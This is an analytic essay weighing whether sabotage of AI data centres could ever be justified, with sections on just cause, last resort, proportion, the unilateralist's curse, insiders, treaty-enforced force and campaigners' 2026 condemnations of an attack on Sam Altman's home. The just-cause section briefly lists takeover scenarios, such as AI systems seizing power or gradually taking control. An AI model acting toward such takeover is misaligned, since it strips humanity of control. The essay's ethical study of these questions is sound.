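The best-known recent defence of sabotage is *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) by Andreas Malm, a Swedish professor. According to Farsight's *The Ethics of Ecological Sabotage*, Malm thinks peaceful climate campaigning has achieved so little that activists may be obliged to form a radical flank that destroys property, though he condemns violence meant to hurt people. Kazez (2023), a philosophy teacher, explains that Malm also argues from history. He says many successful movements, including the suffragettes, used property crime,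 and the climate movement is no less important or urgent than they were, so it should not limit itself to peaceful protest either.

That conclusion also assumes that property crime helped those movements win, but they might have won in spite of it. Verso Books' *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream* complains that Malm explains why people should attack pipelines, which is easy when the threat is so large, but not how, which is harder. Someone who describes the danger of AI at length but simply assumes that sabotage would reduce it leaves the same gap.

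Other defenders start from civil disobedience, in which people usually protest publicly and nonviolently and accept punishment. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert or even violent resistance to serious injustice can also be right, including in broadly democratic countries. Lai argues in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* that anyone who thinks civil disobedience is sometimes justified must think the same of uncivil disobedience.

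None of this gives saboteurs a free hand. Between them, these writers and the theorists of just war ask for a just cause, a last resort, a reasonable prospect of success, harm in proportion to the good achieved, harm only to people who are liable to it, and some accountability to others. (People are liable to harm if their own conduct has cost them the right not to suffer it.)

### A just cause

Attacking a data centre has a just cause only if AI development threatens a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems could seize power, or a small group could use obedient ones to dominate the world. States could go to war to stop a rival from building AGI first. A series of disruptions could end in collapse, or people could gradually hand over control to AI. These dangers rest on different assumptions,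 so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

The list helps to establish a cause, but not everything on it favours sabotage. A state that attacked another's AI might prevent a takeover by machines but start a war.

Some people building AI accept that it is dangerous. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. People disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 article calling for a worldwide halt, commented that its proposals would seem deranged to almost everyone if the risk were about 1 per cent, but that everyone would turn against the machines if it were 50 per cent.

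A sincere belief that AI is dangerous can't be enough to justify sabotage, because people on the other side are sincere too. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some enthusiasts have threatened or called for violence against opponents of AI, arguing that AI could cure disease and anyone who delays it is a murderer. If a forecast of mass death were enough to justify destroying property, it would also justify the violence these enthusiasts threaten or call for.

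### A last resort

Sabotage is a last resort only if lawful ways of slowing AI have failed or there is too little time left to try them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation is still a viable alternative to a race. In the United States, lawful opponents have held up far more data-centre construction than saboteurs have. Karpf says the Luddites broke machines because other kinds of resistance were illegal or ineffective, and he considers local campaigns against data centres the best tool available now. If he is right about the Luddites, their reason for breaking machines does not apply to opponents of AI today.

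Defenders of sabotage can answer that these campaigns have not slowed AI worldwide. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked what people should do when lawmakers refuse to act, given how much money technology companies can spend on politics. This is a serious objection if superintelligence is a year or two away, since treaties usually take longer. But the campaigns could still succeed, because a government that ignores warnings now may respond to a frightening incident months later. A saboteur also has to show that sabotage would work better than the methods that have failed so far.

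Some philosophers don't require uncivil disobedience to be a last resort. Lai, for example, rejects the view that only unfavourable conditions can justify it. If he is right, sabotage could be justified even while lawful options remain, but its defence would depend more on the other conditions.

### Success and proportion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. Most of his case against private violence is that it wouldn't work. He argues that other companies would buy the chips of any company that fell, and that if one researcher stopped, someone else would make the next advance a few months later.

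He contrasts this with climate change. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station reduce carbon dioxide emissions, which helps slightly even if every other station keeps running. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research doesn't save 5 per cent of the people whom superintelligence would kill, because the remaining researchers still build it, only a little later. Malm's argument for sabotaging pipelines therefore applies poorly to data centres, even for someone who accepts everything he says about the climate.

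The delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to make AI safer, but a private attack would gain very little time. Destroying a thousandth of the world's AI chips would leave the stock of compute less than four hours behind schedule after a year. A one-in-180 chance that the attack provokes a reaction that brings dangerous AI forward by a month, or 720 hours, would be enough to cancel that gain.

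If eight billion lives are at stake, the value of four hours and the harm of losing a month both increase in the same proportion, so the size of the stakes doesn't strengthen the case for sabotage.

Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed the research on protest and was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. Backfiring in those studies mostly means losing public support, which might or might not make AI arrive sooner.

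A great power could use sabotage to delay AI development by perhaps a few years. Because this would carry some risk of nuclear war, it is very hard to justify unless the chance of an AI catastrophe is high and somebody has a plan for using the time.

### Who may be harmed

In *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai and Lim (2023) point out that all protest imposes burdens on people who haven't agreed to them. A lawful march, for example, can make a nurse late for work. Lai and Lim argue that some sabotage is fairer than civil disobedience because it can place the burdens on the people responsible for a threat. They think fairness may in some circumstances require activists to choose uncivil methods even when civil ones are available.

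By this argument, most of the private attacks so far in the case of AI were unjustified, including the one in Berlin, where ordinary households and businesses bore nearly all the losses. A peaceful sit-in at a developer's office would have been much fairer by Lai and Lim's test.

An attack on a developer's own training site would be easier to justify. Some philosophers describe such sabotage as defence of oneself or others, arguing that if you may destroy the gun of someone who is about to shoot, you may destroy a machine that threatens people. But breaking the gun removes an immediate threat, while a cluster of chips may be only one of many contributing to a model that might be dangerous later. Most of the developer's shareholders didn't choose the project, and neither did the technicians and firefighters an attack would endanger.

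It is also unclear how far the developers are liable. A chief executive who builds a model despite thinking it could kill everyone is more plausibly liable than one who has examined the evidence and honestly thinks the model is safe. Critics would say that even the first still has a right to a trial.

### Accountability

Unlike people who break the law in public and wait for the police, saboteurs who hide deny everyone else the chance to question them and to punish them if they were wrong. This accountability matters more for AI than for a local dispute because a successful attack would affect billions of people, some of whom hope AI will find a treatment for their illness.

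Lai denies that publicity and acceptance of punishment give civil disobedience a special moral status, but argues in *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice* that it works mainly as a signal. Protesters convince others that they are sincere by making a sacrifice, most of which is the punishment. So even if secrecy is sometimes permissible, a secret attack loses much of what makes law-breaking persuasive. Since a private attack delays AI so little, persuasion is probably the only way it could do much good.

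An attacker can show sincerity by getting caught. The man accused of attacking Altman's home wrote that he had to "lead by example" to show he was sincere, according to a passage from the criminal complaint that another reader of Yudkowsky's essay quoted. But being sincere doesn't make an attacker right, and many people will take this attack as a sign of derangement.

### The unilateralist's curse

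Suppose that everyone who considers sabotage is well-meaning and has thought carefully about all these conditions. Somebody is still likely to get the answer wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of N people can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, and each person has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

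P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging an attack justified, the chance that at least one of them acts is 63 per cent. With 1,000 people it is almost a certainty. Nobody in the group has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. The person who acts is the one with the most favourable view of the attack, and the most favourable of many estimates is usually too high. (Auctions have the same problem, since the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win it.)

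The curse also affects small groups. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a step that does one unit of harm, judged by people whose estimates typically err by one unit in either direction. Each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step is good, so with only four such people, the chance that somebody takes it is about one in two.

Errors about AI are not really independent, because people who worry about it read the same essays and talk to one another. If either all 100 people made the same mistake or none did, the chance of an attack would fall back to 1 per cent, but all 100 might then act.

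Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. Such people can share their evidence, or ask what they would conclude if they knew that everyone else's estimate was less favourable than their own. They can also defer to a law or a majority vote while still disagreeing with it, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

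A defender of sabotage could reply that a group can also be wrong to do nothing. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and show that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one member can block something good, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. The defender could add that AI developers are subject to the curse themselves. If ten companies could build a dangerous model and nine think it too risky, the most optimistic one builds it.

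The reply has some historical support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper concedes it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if past dissidents had conformed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

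Other people's restraint is imperfect evidence that an attack would be wrong. Suppose that, if an attack were justified, 99 well-informed people would all see this, but each would have only an independent 2 per cent chance of daring to act. There would still be a 14 per cent chance that nobody did (0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 0.14). Someone who sees all 99 hold back should become more doubtful that an attack is justified, but can't conclude that they all think it wrong, because some may be afraid of prison.

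Still, the danger of shared inaction is a much better argument for dissent than for sabotage. Ellsberg gave the public information and left the decision about the war to others. If a critic of AI publishes a mistaken warning, other people can examine and reject it, but they can't undo a fire. The curse also affects developers, which is a reason for rules that bind all of them. Saboteurs who each decide privately which developer to stop would add their own errors to the developers' errors.

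### What an insider should do

An employee of a frontier developer may have seen test results that the public hasn't, and may know that a particular model is dangerous. Her judgement therefore deserves more weight than an outsider's. But she has also made promises to her employer and helped to build the model.

The promises don't oblige her to take part in a serious wrong, so she may refuse a task or resign. But that doesn't entitle her to use her access to do damage, which would also mean deceiving colleagues who rely on her. A defender of sabotage will say that a broken promise, like the broken car window, is trivial compared with mass death. That would be right if nothing else depended on trust, but if companies came to see worried employees as potential saboteurs, they would probably keep them away from the most dangerous systems, and so lose the people most likely to notice a problem.

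Complicity is harder to escape. Yudkowsky says AI researchers tell themselves that giving up their enormous salaries wouldn't help much, because others would take their place. He thinks this is true "whether or not you consider it an excuse". It is a weak excuse, because a getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the robbers knew other drivers. Still, a researcher who resigns may slow the work only until she is replaced. An insider who stays to commit sabotage has a worse problem, because she has to keep doing useful work until she acts, which adds to the danger.

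The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced several of these choices. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion possible, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and according to Bostrom and colleagues this started Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The project went on to build the bomb without him.

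Disclosure can achieve more than resignation because it gives other people information they can act on, but it can also spread dangerous information. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, although this might have helped other countries to build one. An insider can reduce that danger by going to a regulator, who can assess the evidence without publishing it.

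An employee who sabotages a project gives nobody else a say in the decision. If 200 colleagues have the same evidence and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they must wreck a harmless project, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. She has the strongest case for stopping the machines herself in an emergency, when a system is already doing harm and she can't reach anyone with authority. Even then, she could do it openly and report it at once, so that others could reverse her decision if she was wrong.

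### Force under a treaty

Yudkowsky opposes private violence but would accept the use of force by governments. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, first published in TIME, called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing such runs required it.

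Many readers took this as a call to bomb data centres. He says they misquoted him, and that he meant states enforcing a ban that was already working, not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one site while all the others kept running. In the 2026 essay he gives the example of North Korea stealing chips and building a secret data centre. He argues that other countries should first warn it plainly, then destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refuses to close it. Readers also reminded him that he had once imagined, in an interview, a treaty under which the great powers would use nuclear weapons. He said he had forgotten the remark, and withdrew it with an apology.

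Force under a treaty meets some of the conditions better than a private attack does. It could succeed because it would apply to every developer at once, and governments would answer to one another for using it. A country could avoid a strike by obeying the treaty. Bostrom and colleagues point out that under national laws, the country with the most favourable view of a risky step will allow it. A treaty would also ease that problem.

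The argument is weakest on proportionality. Yudkowsky doesn't think North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, but he would accept the risk. Anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely will find that appalling. One reader of the 2023 article on the Effective Altruism Forum saw the proposal as a reason to take seriously the case against naive utilitarianism, which recommends extreme acts whenever a rough calculation favours them. Other critics accept Yudkowsky's distinction between predictable and unpredictable force but deny that states use the first kind and everyone else the second. One commenter pointed out that states often use force capriciously, and that Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking the rules.

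His argument also doesn't justify an attack now, because no such treaty exists. A government that bombed a foreign data centre today would be enforcing only its own wishes.

### What campaigners said about violence in 2026

The main groups campaigning against advanced AI all condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years and had no role in the organisation. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but a moderator had warned him over an ambiguous one. PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

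PauseAI's American branch rules out even nonviolent law-breaking. Its director, Holly Elmore, told Fortune she had expelled the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Stop AI said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, said nonviolent organising matters even more now because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

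In late 2025, a co-founder of Stop AI allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. The group says it removed both founders that year.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack on Altman's home "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI and is PauseAI's largest single funder. Mowshowitz, who also takes the danger of extinction seriously, wrote that political violence would be immoral even if it were effective.

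These statements were responses to an attack on a person, so not all of them address sabotage of an empty building. PauseAI's commitment to lawful means rules out such sabotage, as does Stop AI's ban on property damage. Yudkowsky's argument about effectiveness also applies to it.

### Whether predictions of extinction imply violence

Critics say that people who predict extinction can't consistently condemn violence. Mowshowitz collects many examples from social media. Some critics call them cowards who don't believe their own warnings, and others conclude that their condemnations of violence are just public relations. Environmentalists have faced a similar challenge. Hettinger, in *Environmental Disobedience*, suspected that many of them hold views about the environmental crisis that would justify or even require forceful action.

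The inference from the size of the danger to sabotage skips most of the argument, including whether an attack would reduce the danger. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, put it this way: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to a parent killing puppies because a child has cancer. Killing the puppies doesn't help the child, however certain the diagnosis is. One reader thought this comparison unfair to the attackers, who target people they believe are causing the danger. But even removing a cause of the cancer wouldn't help the child if another cause replaced it the next day.

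People who argue against sabotage on the grounds that it wouldn't work can sound as if they would approve of violence that did. Mowshowitz replies that people stress effectiveness because it is the less obvious point, while nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong. Giving both reasons would still be safer, since someone who rejects sabotage only because it fails might change their mind after reading about an attack that seemed to succeed.

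A more plausible version of the criticism is that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long been critical of these groups, made this argument to Fortune. The suspect's history fits her account. According to the Soufan Center, his online activity suggests he moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and then to praise for martyrdom. But this doesn't show that the warnings made him violent. A great many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and a person already drawn to violence might seek out a movement that gives him a reason for it.

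If Weiss-Blatt is partly right, campaigners have a reason to choose their words carefully. Mowshowitz wants them to stop calling developers murderers or saying that the companies brought the violence on themselves, but to keep saying plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. Asking them to drop that prediction altogether would demand much more of them, and would be dangerous if the prediction is true. The same demand would also apply to developers. Platformer notes that Altman responded to the attack with a blog post that asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" but itself described AI in existential terms.
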